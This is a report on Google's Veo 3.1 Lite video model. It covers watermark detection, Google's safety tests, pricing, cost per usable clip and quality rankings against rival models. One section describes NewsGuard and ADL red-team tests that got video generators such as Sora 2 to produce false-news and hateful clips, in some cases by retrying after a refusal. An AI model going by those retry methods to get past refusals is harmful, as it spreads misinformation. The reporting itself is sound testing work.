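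The other is SynthID Detector, a website that Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026 after more than a year of limited testing. It also recognises SynthID marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google plans to add Apple. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, welcomed the wider coverage but objected that users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

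### What a SynthID check cannot show

If a detector finds Google's watermark, Google's AI very probably made or edited at least part of the file, though the rest may be genuine. For example, an advertiser could add a soundtrack from a Google model to real footage. The watermark also does not show whether a video is misleading, since honest advertisements made with Lite carry it too.

Failing to find a watermark does not rule out Lite, especially if the clip has been heavily edited. Google tells users that a missing mark means its AI did not make the file, but warns on the same help page that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

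It also cannot show that a clip is real, because many other models do not use SynthID. Google's detector in the Gemini app recognises only marks from Google's own tools. The newer website covers some partners, but not necessarily everything they make. OpenAI, for example, began with images and added audio on 31 July 2026. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) notes that many publicly available models still add no watermark.

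Chatbots often fail to recognize AI-generated videos that have no watermark. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's Sora and asked three chatbots about them. Gemini did best but failed to identify 78% of the test videos as AI-generated, The Decoder reported. ChatGPT missed 92.5% and xAI's Grok missed 95%. When the videos carried Sora's visible watermark, all three chatbots usually cited it as evidence that the videos were AI-generated, according to NewsGuard.

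A working watermark helps only if somebody checks for it. In June 2025 an eight-second clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole in Mexico City went viral, apparently as part of a television report. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025), a fact-check, found that the clip carried SynthID and a visible Veo logo in the corner, but viewers still took it for real news. Social media companies could automatically check and label videos, but Indicator, a publication about digital deception, wrote that their promises to do so "have fallen short".

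### Google's own safety tests

Google DeepMind published Lite's model card on 8 April 2026, eight days after developers gained access to the model. Google may have run its tests before the release, but early customers had to start without the card.

The model card's only safety finding is that Google's tests showed no decline in safety from Veo 3.1 to Lite. It does not describe the tests or give any scores, and it reports no dangerous-capability tests of Lite itself. It refers readers to the Veo 3 card, dated 23 May 2025, for known limitations and evaluation methods.

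According to Google's technical report on Veo 3, a team separate from the developers tested the model with prompts designed to produce banned content, including deepfakes, misinformation and violence. Google found violations and fixed specific problems before launch, but did not publish how often the violations occurred.

To test Veo 3 for bias, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions. The model tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt did not specify race. Google also found that it wrongly associated certain words with particular groups of people.

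Google's dangerous-capability tests covered cybersecurity, the use of software tools and self-replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. For instance, the testers tried to make lessons in basic hacking and viral videos that could raise money. They found little evidence of risk. Veo 3 was poor at producing readable text, made small visual errors that showed its videos were AI-generated, and favoured dramatic camera work unlike amateur footage. It also drew weapons and nuclear equipment too inaccurately to give an attacker meaningful help.

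Veo 3 could turn a photograph of a person into deepfake videos that Google called "quite good", although they were worse than those from specialised deepfake tools and harder to control, particularly the speech. Google suggested in the Veo 3 card that SynthID could partly reduce the risk from deepfakes.

These findings are a weak guide to Lite. Google published the Veo 3 card ten months before Lite's release and had improved its video models by then. Some of the reassuring results depended on flaws that developers were trying to remove, such as visual errors and poor text. The comparison with Veo 3.1 shows only that Google found Lite no less safe than a more expensive model. The published tests also measured what a model could make, not how much of it a user could afford.

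### Independent tests of other models

NewsGuard also tested how readily Sora 2, which OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, would produce false news. Its analysts requested videos based on 20 false claims and got them for 16 (80%), according to TechNewsWorld's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Found To Generate False Claim Videos*. Most of the results looked like news broadcasts, with a presenter reading the false claim. Sora produced videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

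NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that the analysts made up to two more attempts when Sora refused, so the 80% figure reflects up to three attempts per claim, not a single request. The sample was also small. If it was random, the success rate for similar claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 antisemitic or otherwise hateful prompts to Sora 1, Sora 2, Hedra's Character-3 and Google's Veo 3. The tools produced videos at least 40% of the time, and Sora 2 refused most often. This test measured hateful content, so its results are not comparable with NewsGuard's.

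Companies differed widely in how they restricted likenesses of real people. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed almost anything, Sora was highly restricted, and ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

These results cannot replace a test of Lite, because the researchers tested other models before Lite existed, and refusals depend on each company's filters as well as on the model. No equivalent independent test of Lite appears to be public.

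### Whether low prices increase misuse

One concern is that cheap video will increase misuse. Google promotes Lite for high-volume use, and at five cents a second, a thousand eight-second clips cost $400. A scammer could test many versions of a false advertisement, and a spammer could profit from clips that each earn very little. NewsGuard warned that videos like those in its Sora test could make foreign influence operations "cheaper to produce at scale".

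The same argument applies to low-grade video that deceives nobody but crowds out better material. Johnson (2025), in *Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream*, described making a dozen clips of news reports, disasters and other scenes in about a day. A program using a cheap model could make far more.

Paying customers leave records. Google kept Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for violations, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Automated systems scanned for banned content, and staff could review suspicious projects. Google could then limit or suspend access, or permanently close an account for serious violations. New customers were also limited to ten Veo requests a day, which would have prevented them from producing clips in bulk.

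These controls have gaps. Records help Google trace an offender afterwards, but a clip can spread within hours. Vertex AI allows far more requests than the Gemini API's lowest tier. When someone uses Lite through a reseller, Google may see only the reseller's account and would need the reseller's help to identify the customer.

Another reply is that people who want to deceive already have alternatives. Anyone with a powerful consumer graphics card can run an open model such as Wan2.1 without paying per clip, and Google has no record of what they make. Lite's low price changes little for people with the equipment and skill to do this. It matters more to people without that equipment and skill, who can rent a model that produces picture and sound together.

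Price may also not be what limits deception. The pothole video that fooled many viewers was a single eight-second clip, which would have been affordable at Standard's price too. Someone running an influence campaign also needs a believable story, accounts that platforms do not remove, and an audience. Spammers depend much more on volume, because they earn little from each clip. Cheap video is therefore more worrying as a source of low-grade content than as a tool for carefully targeted deception.

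There is little direct evidence on whether cheaper video generation leads to more misuse. No published study appears to compare misuse before and after a price cut, and Google has not released figures for the Lite requests it blocks or the accounts it suspends. Researchers could use SynthID to estimate how many videos on a social network came from Google's models, but they would miss clips from models that add no watermark. A rise in watermarked clips could also just mean that people had switched to Google from another company.

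## What a clip costs, and the price cut to Veo 3.1 Fast

Google charges for Veo by the second of finished video, at a rate that depends on the version and the resolution. In spring 2026, Lite cost five cents a second at 720p and eight cents at 1080p. On 7 April, a week after Lite's release, Google cut the price of Fast by between 14% and 33%, depending on the resolution, and left the prices of Lite and Standard unchanged.

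### Prices before and after 7 April

These were the prices per second on the Gemini API, for video with sound.

| Version | Resolution | Until 6 April 2026 | From 7 April 2026 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 720p | $0.05 | $0.05 | None |
| Lite | 1080p | $0.08 | $0.08 | None |
| Fast | 720p | $0.15 | $0.10 | 33% |
| Fast | 1080p | $0.15 | $0.12 | 20% |
| Fast | 4K | $0.35 | $0.30 | 14% |
| Standard | 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $0.40 | None |
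| Standard | 4K | $0.60 | $0.60 | None |

The old prices for Fast and Standard come from Google's pricing page before Lite came out, and the new prices for all three versions come from a later edition of that page. The Decoder published the old and new prices side by side when Lite launched, and its figures match Google's.

Before the cut, Fast cost the same at 720p and 1080p. Google cut the 720p price more, where Fast had cost three times as much as Lite. It also lowered the prices of Veo 3 Fast, the previous generation, to match the new Fast prices at both resolutions. The only reason Google gave for the cut was to let more developers add video to their products.

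Veo had already become much cheaper. The first Veo 3 preview on the Gemini API cost $0.75 a second, according to a reply in *What's going on here?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. At that price, an eight-second clip cost $6.00 in summer 2025. In spring 2026, a clip of the same length cost $3.20 on Veo 3.1 Standard and $0.40 on Lite at 720p. Veo 2, which makes silent clips, still cost $0.35 a second, seven times as much as Lite with sound.

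### Was Lite less than half the price of Fast?

This table shows Lite's price as a share of Fast's, for comparison with the "less than 50%" that Google promised at launch.

| Resolution | Until 6 April | From 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 720p | 33% | 50% |
| 1080p | 53% | 67% |

For video with sound, the claim was true only at 720p, and only for a week. At 1080p, Lite cost slightly more than half as much as Fast even at launch. After the cut, Lite cost exactly half as much as Fast at 720p and two-thirds as much at 1080p. Google announced the cut in the same post as the claim, so it knew the comparison would soon be out of date. The Decoder repeated the claim in its headline, although its own table showed it was false at 1080p.

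The cut also made it cheaper to choose Fast for its extra features. At 1080p, Fast cost seven cents a second more than Lite at launch and four cents more after the cut. Unlike Lite, Fast accepts reference images, which can help keep a presenter's face the same between shots. A 30-second advertisement at 1080p takes four eight-second clips, so after the cut it cost $1.28 more to make with Fast. Few advertisers would give up a consistent presenter to save that much. The saving matters more to a service that makes thousands of unrelated clips and has less need for the extra features.

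### The price of one clip

The price of a clip is the rate multiplied by its length. Google does not charge separately for the prompt or the opening image.

| Clip with sound | Lite | Fast until 6 April | Fast from 7 April | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, 720p | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| 6 seconds, 720p | $0.30 | $0.90 | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| 8 seconds, 720p | $0.40 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
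| 8 seconds, 1080p | $0.64 | $1.20 | $0.96 | $3.20 |
| 8 seconds, 4K | Not offered | $2.80 | $2.40 | $4.80 |

A 1080p clip must be at least eight seconds long, so a developer who needs only four seconds still pays $0.64, or 16 cents for each second kept. A four-second clip at 720p costs $0.20.

The 30-second advertisement costs $1.50 on Lite at 720p, $3.00 on Fast after the cut and $12.00 on Standard. At 1080p the developer pays for 32 seconds, and the totals are $2.56 on Lite, $3.84 on Fast and $12.80 on Standard. These totals cover one attempt per clip, and some clips will probably need more.

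### A budget for 10,000 clips a month

Suppose a property website makes a six-second clip at 720p for each of 10,000 new listings a month. Those 60,000 seconds of video would cost $3,000 a month with Lite, $6,000 with Fast and $24,000 with Standard. Before the price cut, Fast would have cost $9,000.

A new customer could not spend this much. Google's *Billing* guide for Gemini API customers lists monthly spending caps of $250 in Tier 1, $2,000 in Tier 2 and at least $20,000 in Tier 3. Even the Lite budget therefore requires Tier 3, unless Google agrees to raise a lower tier's cap. The Standard budget would also exceed the lowest Tier 3 cap.

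A customer who reaches the cap loses access to the Gemini API in every project on the same billing account until the first of the next month. But a Tier 1 customer using only Veo would hit the limit of ten Veo requests a day long before the spending cap. Ten six-second clips a day on Lite at 720p would cost $93 in a 31-day month.

### Drafting on Lite and finishing on Standard

Developers can also try out ideas with Lite and pay for Standard only once. Gupta (2026), in *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability*, recommends Lite for rapid iteration and Standard for "final production cuts".

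Ten eight-second drafts on Lite at 720p cost $4.00, and one final clip on Standard costs $3.20. The total of $7.20 is about 80% less than the $35.20 that eleven clips on Standard would cost.

This comparison favors Lite, because a developer who drafts on Standard can publish the best draft, so ten Standard clips, at $32.00, might be enough. The developer who drafts on Lite may also need several attempts at the final clip. The mixed approach still costs less than ten Standard clips if the final clip takes no more than eight attempts, which would bring the total to $29.60.

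A good draft on Lite does not guarantee a good clip on Standard. Even on one model, different starting noise can produce a different actor, camera angle or timing, and setting a seed does not fully prevent this. Standard may also respond differently to the same noise and prompt, since Google sells it as a separate model.

Drafts are more useful for testing the prompt. They can show that a description is ambiguous, that eight seconds is too short for the action, or that a line of dialogue sounds wrong, but they can't test reference images.

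A developer can keep more of a successful draft in the final clip by saving its first frame and giving it to Standard as the opening image. The final clip then starts with the same composition, people and lighting. If the draft ends well, its last frame can serve as the closing image. The movement and sound between those frames may still change.

A developer can also keep the Lite clip and enlarge it. On 3 April, Gupta announced a separate Veo upscaling service on Vertex AI that can enlarge existing video to 1080p or 4K, whichever model or camera made it. Upscaling preserves the movement and timing the developer approved, but it cannot correct a badly drawn hand. The service began as a private preview, open only to selected customers, and Google Cloud's price list for Veo does not include it.

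### The cost per usable clip

A low price per second can be misleading if the developer has to discard more clips. The average cost of each usable clip is

$$C=\frac{p\times s}{a}$$

- $C$ is the average cost of one usable clip.
- $p$ is the price per second.
- $s$ is the length of the clip in seconds.
- $a$ is the share of clips that the developer accepts, from 0 to 1.

The formula divides by the share accepted because a developer who accepts one clip in four needs four attempts on average. An eight-second clip on Lite at 720p costs $0.40, so at that rate each usable clip costs $1.60. If the same developer accepted half of the clips from Fast, which cost $0.80 each, a usable clip would also cost $1.60 and Lite would have no price advantage.

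For clips of the same length, the two models cost the same per usable clip when

$$\frac{a_{\text{Lite}}}{a_{\text{Fast}}}=\frac{p_{\text{Lite}}}{p_{\text{Fast}}}$$

After the cut, the ratio on the right was 0.50 at 720p and 0.67 at 1080p. Lite was therefore cheaper per accepted clip if developers accepted its clips more than half as often as Fast's at 720p, or more than two-thirds as often at 1080p. The table gives some examples.

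| Share of Fast clips accepted | Lite is cheaper at 720p above | Lite is cheaper at 1080p above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 60% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 30% | 15% | 20% |

At launch, the ratios were only 0.33 and 0.53, so the April cut raised the standard that Lite had to meet.

Google has not published acceptance rates for either model. Lite and Fast scored close together in the comparison in Google's model card. If they are that close in practice, developers should accept their clips about equally often, and Lite would keep its full price advantage. But the comparison only shows which of two clips was better, and both may have been unusable. Google's test prompts may also be easier or harder than a particular customer's.

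A developer can measure directly how often each model fails. Generating 50 eight-second clips with each model at 720p would cost $60 in total at the prices after the cut. Each measured rate could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, so the test could show whether Lite fails far more often than Fast, but it couldn't detect a small difference.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking clips. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each clip, every attempt costs another $0.25, whichever model made it. With review included, an eight-second attempt at 720p costs $0.65 on Lite and $1.05 on Fast, so developers would have to accept Lite's clips at least 62% as often as Fast's for Lite to be cheaper. At 1080p, the figure rises to 74%. Higher review costs reduce the savings from a cheaper model that produces more rejects.

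### Blocked and failed requests

A clip that a developer rejects costs the full price, but Google does not charge for one that its filters block. The share of clips accepted should therefore exclude blocked ones. In *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a forum post about Standard and Fast, a developer quotes the message Google returned when it blocked a clip over its sound: "You have not been charged for this attempt."

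The developer complained about the daily request limit. The same harmless historical scene had failed three times in a row, and each failure counted against the limit. With a limit of ten, three failures use up 30% of the day's requests. According to Google's billing guide, requests that fail with error codes 400 or 500 are free but still count against the customer's quota.

Billing for failed videos is less clear on Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* says that Google charges only for requests that return code 200, the standard web code for success. However, a video job can fail several minutes after Google accepts the request, and the rule does not specify whether Google charges for it then. In another forum post, *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a developer asked how Google bills for blocked prompts, blocked videos and partly filtered results, because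 the documentation did not cover each case.

Some customers believe Google charged them for failed attempts. In *Charged for nothing in Vertex AI?*, MAIDOT reported a bill of almost €22 after a couple of attempts with the Veo 3.1 preview produced nothing. F1lou described a similar problem with Veo 3 in *Google AI studio with Api key*. Forum replies sent both to billing support, and neither thread shows whether the charges were mistakes.

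MAIDOT's bill may have been that large because Vertex AI can make four clips per request. Two requests for four eight-second clips each would cost $25.60 on Standard, or about €22 at $1.16 to the euro. This would not explain why no video arrived. Customers can check their charges by recording each job's identifier and result, then comparing them with the bill.

### Paying in advance

The Gemini API has no free tier for Veo, so even one test clip requires a paid account. New Google Cloud customers can't use their $300 credit on the API either.

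On 23 March 2026, eight days before Lite's release, Google began requiring some new customers to pay in advance. The minimum payment is $5, which buys 100 seconds of Lite at 720p, or twelve eight-second clips with $0.20 left over. Unused credit expires after a year, and Google normally doesn't refund it.

When the credit runs out, all access keys on the billing account stop working at once. An app that makes clips for customers would then fail for all of them until the developer paid again. Developers can avoid this by setting up automatic payments, with a monthly limit in case a faulty program spends too much. They can also set a spending cap for each project, but billing data can arrive about ten minutes late, so a busy program may exceed the cap.

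### Discounts, silent video and Vertex AI

Google halves the price of many of its text and image models for customers who use batch processing, which means submitting many requests together and waiting longer for the results. It lists no batch price for Veo on the Gemini API or Vertex AI, so the property website would pay the full rate even if it could wait until the next day for its clips. Google advertises volume discounts for large business customers but does not publish the amounts.

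Vertex AI charges the same as the Gemini API for video with sound, and the prices on Google Cloud's most recent list are unchanged since April. Unlike the Gemini API, Vertex AI charges less for silent video.

| Version | Resolution | With sound, per second | Silent, per second | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 720p | $0.05 | $0.03 | 40% |
| Lite | 1080p | $0.08 | $0.05 | 38% |
| Fast | 720p | $0.10 | $0.08 | 20% |
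| Fast | 1080p | $0.12 | $0.10 | 17% |
| Fast | 4K | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |
| Standard | 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Standard | 4K | $0.60 | $0.40 | 33% |

Silent clips suit developers who plan to add their own music or narration. Without sound, the 30-second advertisement would cost $0.90 on Lite at 720p instead of $1.50, and the property website's monthly bill would fall from $3,000 to $1,800. The Gemini API always generates sound, so developers who use it pay for the soundtrack even if they discard it.

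At these prices, silent Lite costs 38% as much as silent Fast at 720p and exactly half as much at 1080p. Google made its "less than 50%" claim when announcing Lite for the Gemini API, but the claim still holds for silent 720p video on Vertex AI.

### Prices per video and per second

Several customers misunderstood the price because Google AI Studio displayed it differently from the documentation. In *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a forum user reported that the website listed Lite's output price as $0.05 per video at 720p. The user made one eight-second clip and paid $0.40, which is the correct charge at $0.05 per second. Someone replied, promising to look into making the display clearer.

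Another developer found the same conflict for Standard. In *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient* [sic], the developer asked whether $0.40 was the price of a whole video, as Google AI Studio indicated, or of one second, as the documentation said. The pricing page confirms that the price is per second.

The mistake predates Veo 3.1. The user who started *What's going on here?* paid $220 for 35 Veo 3 clips, thinking $0.75 was the price of eight seconds. It was the price of one second, so 35 eight-second clips cost $210, which is close to the amount charged, and the user accepted this explanation.

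Someone who read Lite's price as five cents per video rather than per second would expect to pay $500 for the property website's 10,000 clips but owe $3,000. If they made the same mistake with Standard, they would expect to pay $4,000 but owe $24,000.

Google Cloud's price list has also become harder to read. An earlier edition gave Veo prices "/second", but the latest one gives them per "1 count" without defining a count in the Veo table. The amounts are the same, so a count must still mean one second. A new customer can check this by generating one four-second clip on Lite at 720p and confirming that the charge is $0.20.

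## Quality and price against rival models in spring 2026

Google published only one measure of Lite's quality, Google DeepMind's comparison with Fast. Developers needed other sources to compare Lite with Standard or another company's model.

The best outside evidence comes from rankings based on blind votes, in which people compare two clips without knowing which models made them. In the one major ranking that included Lite, voters liked it almost as much as Standard. They clearly preferred two Chinese models, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, but both cost more than Lite.

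### How blind votes become a score

Arena is one of two organisations that run the best-known video rankings. On its public website, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models each make a clip, and the user votes for the better one (Arena user guide, 2026). Since 10 March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, writes its own prompts and recruits its own voters. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* for late 2026 requires voters to play each clip for at least eight seconds and asks them to wear headphones when the clips have sound. About one in five pairs of clips is a check with an obvious answer. If a voter does badly on these checks, the company throws out every vote from that session. Some of these rules may be newer than Lite's scores.

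Both organisations convert the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

- $E$ is the share of votes that the first model should win against the second.
- $d$ is the first model's score minus the second's.

| Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
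|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 19 | 53% |
| 117 | 66% |
| 136 | 69% |
| 400 | 91% |

Artificial Analysis calculates all the scores together using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which finds the scores that best fit the votes. A win against a strong video model therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.

Within each ranking, only the differences between scores are meaningful. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis set an older model, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro, at 1,000 points and measured the others against it. Arena uses a different scale, so scores from the two rankings can't be compared.

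### Lite's scores

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked Lite twelfth of 23 models in mid-2026, with a score of 1,075 (margin of error ±10). In August, its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked Lite fourteenth of 31, with a score of 1,068 (±7). The table compares these scores with those of the other Veo 3.1 models and the main rivals from early 2026.

| Model | Text-to-video, mid-2026 | Image-to-video, August 2026 |
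|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1,211 ±9 | 1,192 ±7 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,211 ±10 | 1,085 ±7 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | 1,094 ±9 | 1,085 ±7 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro (1080p) | 1,093 ±9 | 1,071 ±6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,089 ±9 | 1,073 ±6 |
| Grok Imagine | 1,078 ±9 | 1,076 ±6 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 1,075 ±10 | 1,068 ±7 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 ±10 | 956 ±7 |

The three Veo 3.1 models scored close together. In text-to-video, Standard led Fast by five points, which means that voters would choose it about 51% of the time. It led Lite by 19 points, or about 53% of votes. If the two models' errors are independent, the true gap between Standard and Lite is probably between 6 and 32 points, so Standard would win 51% to 55% of votes. At 1080p, Standard cost five times as much as Lite.

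Google DeepMind reported that Lite won 54.6% of text-to-video comparisons with Fast, while scores from Artificial Analysis imply a win rate of about 48%. The difference is a little too large to attribute to chance, but the two tests used different prompts and different judges, and either could explain it. The results are closer for image-to-video generation, where Google reported 47.2% for Lite and the August scores from Artificial Analysis imply 49%. In both tests, Lite's win rate is within five percentage points of 50%, which supports Google's decision to sell it as a cheaper alternative to Fast for simple requests.

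Seedance 2.0, the joint leader, was well ahead of all three. Its 117-point lead over Standard means it would win about 66% of votes between the two, and its 136-point lead over Lite means it would win about 69%.

Arena seems never to have ranked Lite. Its changelog lists dozens of new video models up to 26 October 2026 but not Lite, although Arena does not promise that the list is complete. Arena's text-to-video ranking included nine Google models on 6 March, before Lite existed, and still nine on 12 May. ByteDance's best model had 1,457 points on the later date, and Google's best had 1,372. With an 85-point gap, ByteDance's model would be expected to win about 62% of votes between the two, which is close to the result from Artificial Analysis.

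The only independent evidence on Lite's quality comes from Artificial Analysis, and it covers one resolution. The company tests models at 1080p where they offer it, and it lists Lite's 1080p price. Developers who pay five cents a second get 720p. Their clips may look just as good on a phone, but nobody appears to have published votes on them.

### The models that arrived between January and April

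The market had changed a lot in the two months before Lite's release. The first new rival was Grok Imagine 1.0, from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Arena added a 480p version to its rankings on 28 January 2026 and a 720p version a week later. Through xAI's API, developers could buy clips of up to 15 seconds at 720p, with dialogue, sound effects and music. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok Imagine immediately ranked first in both main Artificial Analysis rankings, ahead of Veo 3.1. By mid-2026 it had fallen to eleventh for text-to-video with sound, three points above Lite.

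Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, released Kling 3.0 in February. The model makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, and developers could buy it in several versions, at 720p or 1080p. Voters rated the best version about as highly as Veo 3.1 Standard.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.0 in China in February and later brought it to paying users of its video editor CapCut in many other countries. The model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound, at 480p or 720p, and a single clip can include several shots. Users can supply up to nine images, three videos and three sound recordings as references. Two 15-second Seedance clips could fill the 30-second advertisement that takes four clips on Lite, and the references would give much better control over the presenter's appearance.

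It is less clear whether developers outside China could buy Seedance in spring. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists API access through two ByteDance cloud services, BytePlus and Volcengine, and through resellers such as Higgsfield. Artificial Analysis marked it "No API available" in its mid-2026 ranking, but by August the company was listing a price. Access probably opened in stages, and developers could not rely on having it in March or April.

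Using ByteDance's model also carried a legal risk. After a clip with likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt circulated, six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. ByteDance added safeguards to CapCut, but DeepLearning.AI could not establish whether they also applied to clips that developers made through resellers. An advertising agency might reasonably have chosen a lower-ranked model because of the legal risk alone.

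Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, which also generates sound, appeared on the rankings in early April, a few days after Lite's release. It was in closed beta, so most developers could not buy it, and in mid-2026 Artificial Analysis still listed its API as "Coming soon".

HappyHorse's results are another reason to treat early scores with caution. In April, it scored 1,168 points with voters for image-to-video with sound, just behind Seedance. By August it had fallen to 1,085, level with Veo 3.1 Standard, while Seedance had gained ten points. One possible explanation is that the version on sale differed from the one in the beta test. A change of host could also move a score abruptly, because under its current rules Artificial Analysis discards votes on a model's earlier clips when the model moves to a new host. The company has not explained the fall.

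Developers could also choose an open model. Lightricks, an Israeli software company, released LTX-2.3 in March, and its LTX models were the only open ones in the mid-2026 ranking with sound. Voters would prefer Lite to LTX-2.3 Fast, the better of the two LTX-2.3 versions, about 64% of the time. Alibaba's Wan2.2 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5 are other well-known open models. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, used both to make five- or ten-second clips at 720p. Neither produces sound, so a developer would need a second model for the soundtrack.

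### Prices per minute

Companies quote prices per second, per minute, in credits or in tokens, so the table converts them to dollars per minute of video with sound. The rivals' prices come from the two Artificial Analysis rankings above, which list one price for each version of a model.

| Model | 720p | 1080p | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 Fast | Not listed | $2.40 | Mid-2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $3.00 | $4.80 | From 31 March |
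| Grok Imagine | $4.20 | Not offered | Mid-2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $6.00 | $7.20 | From 7 April |
| PixVerse V6 | Not listed | $6.90 | Mid-2026 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | Not listed | $9.60 | Mid-2026 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $9.07 | Not offered in spring | August |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Not listed | $13.20 | August |
| Kling 3.0 | $15.12 | $20.16 | Mid-2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | $24.00 | $24.00 | From 31 March |

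At 720p, Lite cost $3.00 a minute, 29% less than its nearest competitor, xAI's Grok Imagine, at $4.20. The ranking lists Lite at $4.80, its price for 1080p video, which Grok Imagine could not produce. Voters rated the two models almost equally, so a developer might choose Lite for its price or its 1080p option, and Grok Imagine for its longer clips.

The property website that needs 1,000 minutes of video a month would pay $3,000 for Lite at 720p, $4,200 for Grok Imagine and $15,120 for Kling 3.0.

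### Errors and old figures in published prices

Several of these prices need checking. Artificial Analysis still listed Veo 3.1 Fast at $9.00 a minute in August, four months after Google cut the 1080p price to $7.20. *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an October edition of Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking, lists the correct price.

The same edition lists Kling 3.0 Pro at $10.08 and the related Kling 3.0 Omni Pro at $8.40, both exactly half their earlier figures. Either Kuaishou halved its prices or Artificial Analysis corrected a mistake. If it was a correction, Kling may have cost about $10 a minute at 1080p all along, still more than twice as much as Lite but much less than the $15 to $20 that developers would have seen on the ranking in spring.

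Seedance's price is harder to establish because developers could buy the model from several companies. Higgsfield charged $0.30 a second at 720p in spring, or $18.00 a minute, twice the price Artificial Analysis listed in August. *涨价与降价并存* (程, 2026), a Chinese report, supports the lower figure for customers who bought directly from ByteDance. It reports that ByteDance began selling a smaller version, Seedance 2.0 Mini, on 15 June at about 0.5 yuan per second of 720p video, half the price of the full model. The full model therefore cost about 60 yuan a minute, or roughly $8.60 at seven yuan to the dollar. In October, Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 at $22.45 a minute without the earlier "720p" label, which suggests the new price was for 1080p.

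Some articles also gave too low a price for Google's most expensive model, Veo 3.1 Standard, which cost $12 a minute for silent video and $24 with sound. DeepLearning.AI's article on Grok Imagine put Veo 3.1 at $12 a minute "with audio", and RCTV's *AI video landscape 2026* gave the same figure for Vertex AI.

### Had Chinese models already won on price?

By April 2026, Chinese companies led in votes on quality, but their leading models were much more expensive than Lite for developers buying through an API. ByteDance's own price for Seedance 2.0 was about three times Lite's at 720p, and Higgsfield's price for it was six times Lite's. On the mid-2026 ranking, the cheapest model from a major Chinese developer was PixVerse V6 at $6.90 a minute, 44% more than Lite at 1080p. Voters placed it nine points below Lite, which is within the margin of error.

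The models that cost less than Lite at 1080p scored considerably lower. LTX-2.3 Fast cost half as much as Lite. Agnes-Video-V2.0, which Sapiens AI released in May, cost $0.30 a minute, but Lite would win about 75% of votes against it.

Vidu Q3 Turbo comes closest to supporting the claim. This Chinese model dates from February and cost $3.90 a minute when Artificial Analysis added it in August, 19% less than Lite at 1080p. It scored 31 points lower for image-to-video, which means voters would prefer Lite only about 54% of the time. If Vidu Q3 Turbo cost the same in spring, at least one Chinese company was already selling a slightly weaker model for less than Lite.

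Subscribers in China could pay much less than developers. According to 程, one experienced creator calculated that a 15-second video on Jimeng, ByteDance's consumer service, had cost about 0.65 yuan, or roughly 37 cents a minute, an eighth of Lite's lowest price. But Jimeng began raising prices the day after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, and after several increases the same video could cost up to 5.03 yuan, or about $2.90 a minute. Such a subscription is also of little use to a company that wants to generate thousands of clips from its own software.

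ByteDance raised its consumer prices in the week of Lite's release, apparently because it was short of computing power. When it opened Seedance 2.0 to all users, they soon had to wait eight to ten hours for a clip, and some waited a full day. Kuaishou, which runs the other of the two largest Chinese video services, saw an opportunity and on 1 April began a three-month offer that gave most of its paying members 10% or 20% off.

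The claim that Chinese models had won on price was premature in spring, but it became much stronger by autumn as API prices in China fell. Seedance 2.0 Mini cost roughly $4.30 a minute at 720p in June, still above Lite's $3.00. In October, 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reported that Vidu Q4 Preview had launched at prices from 0.09 yuan a second, or about 77 cents a minute. That lowest rate may apply only to low-resolution video or a limited offer, but it is about a quarter of Lite's lowest price with sound.

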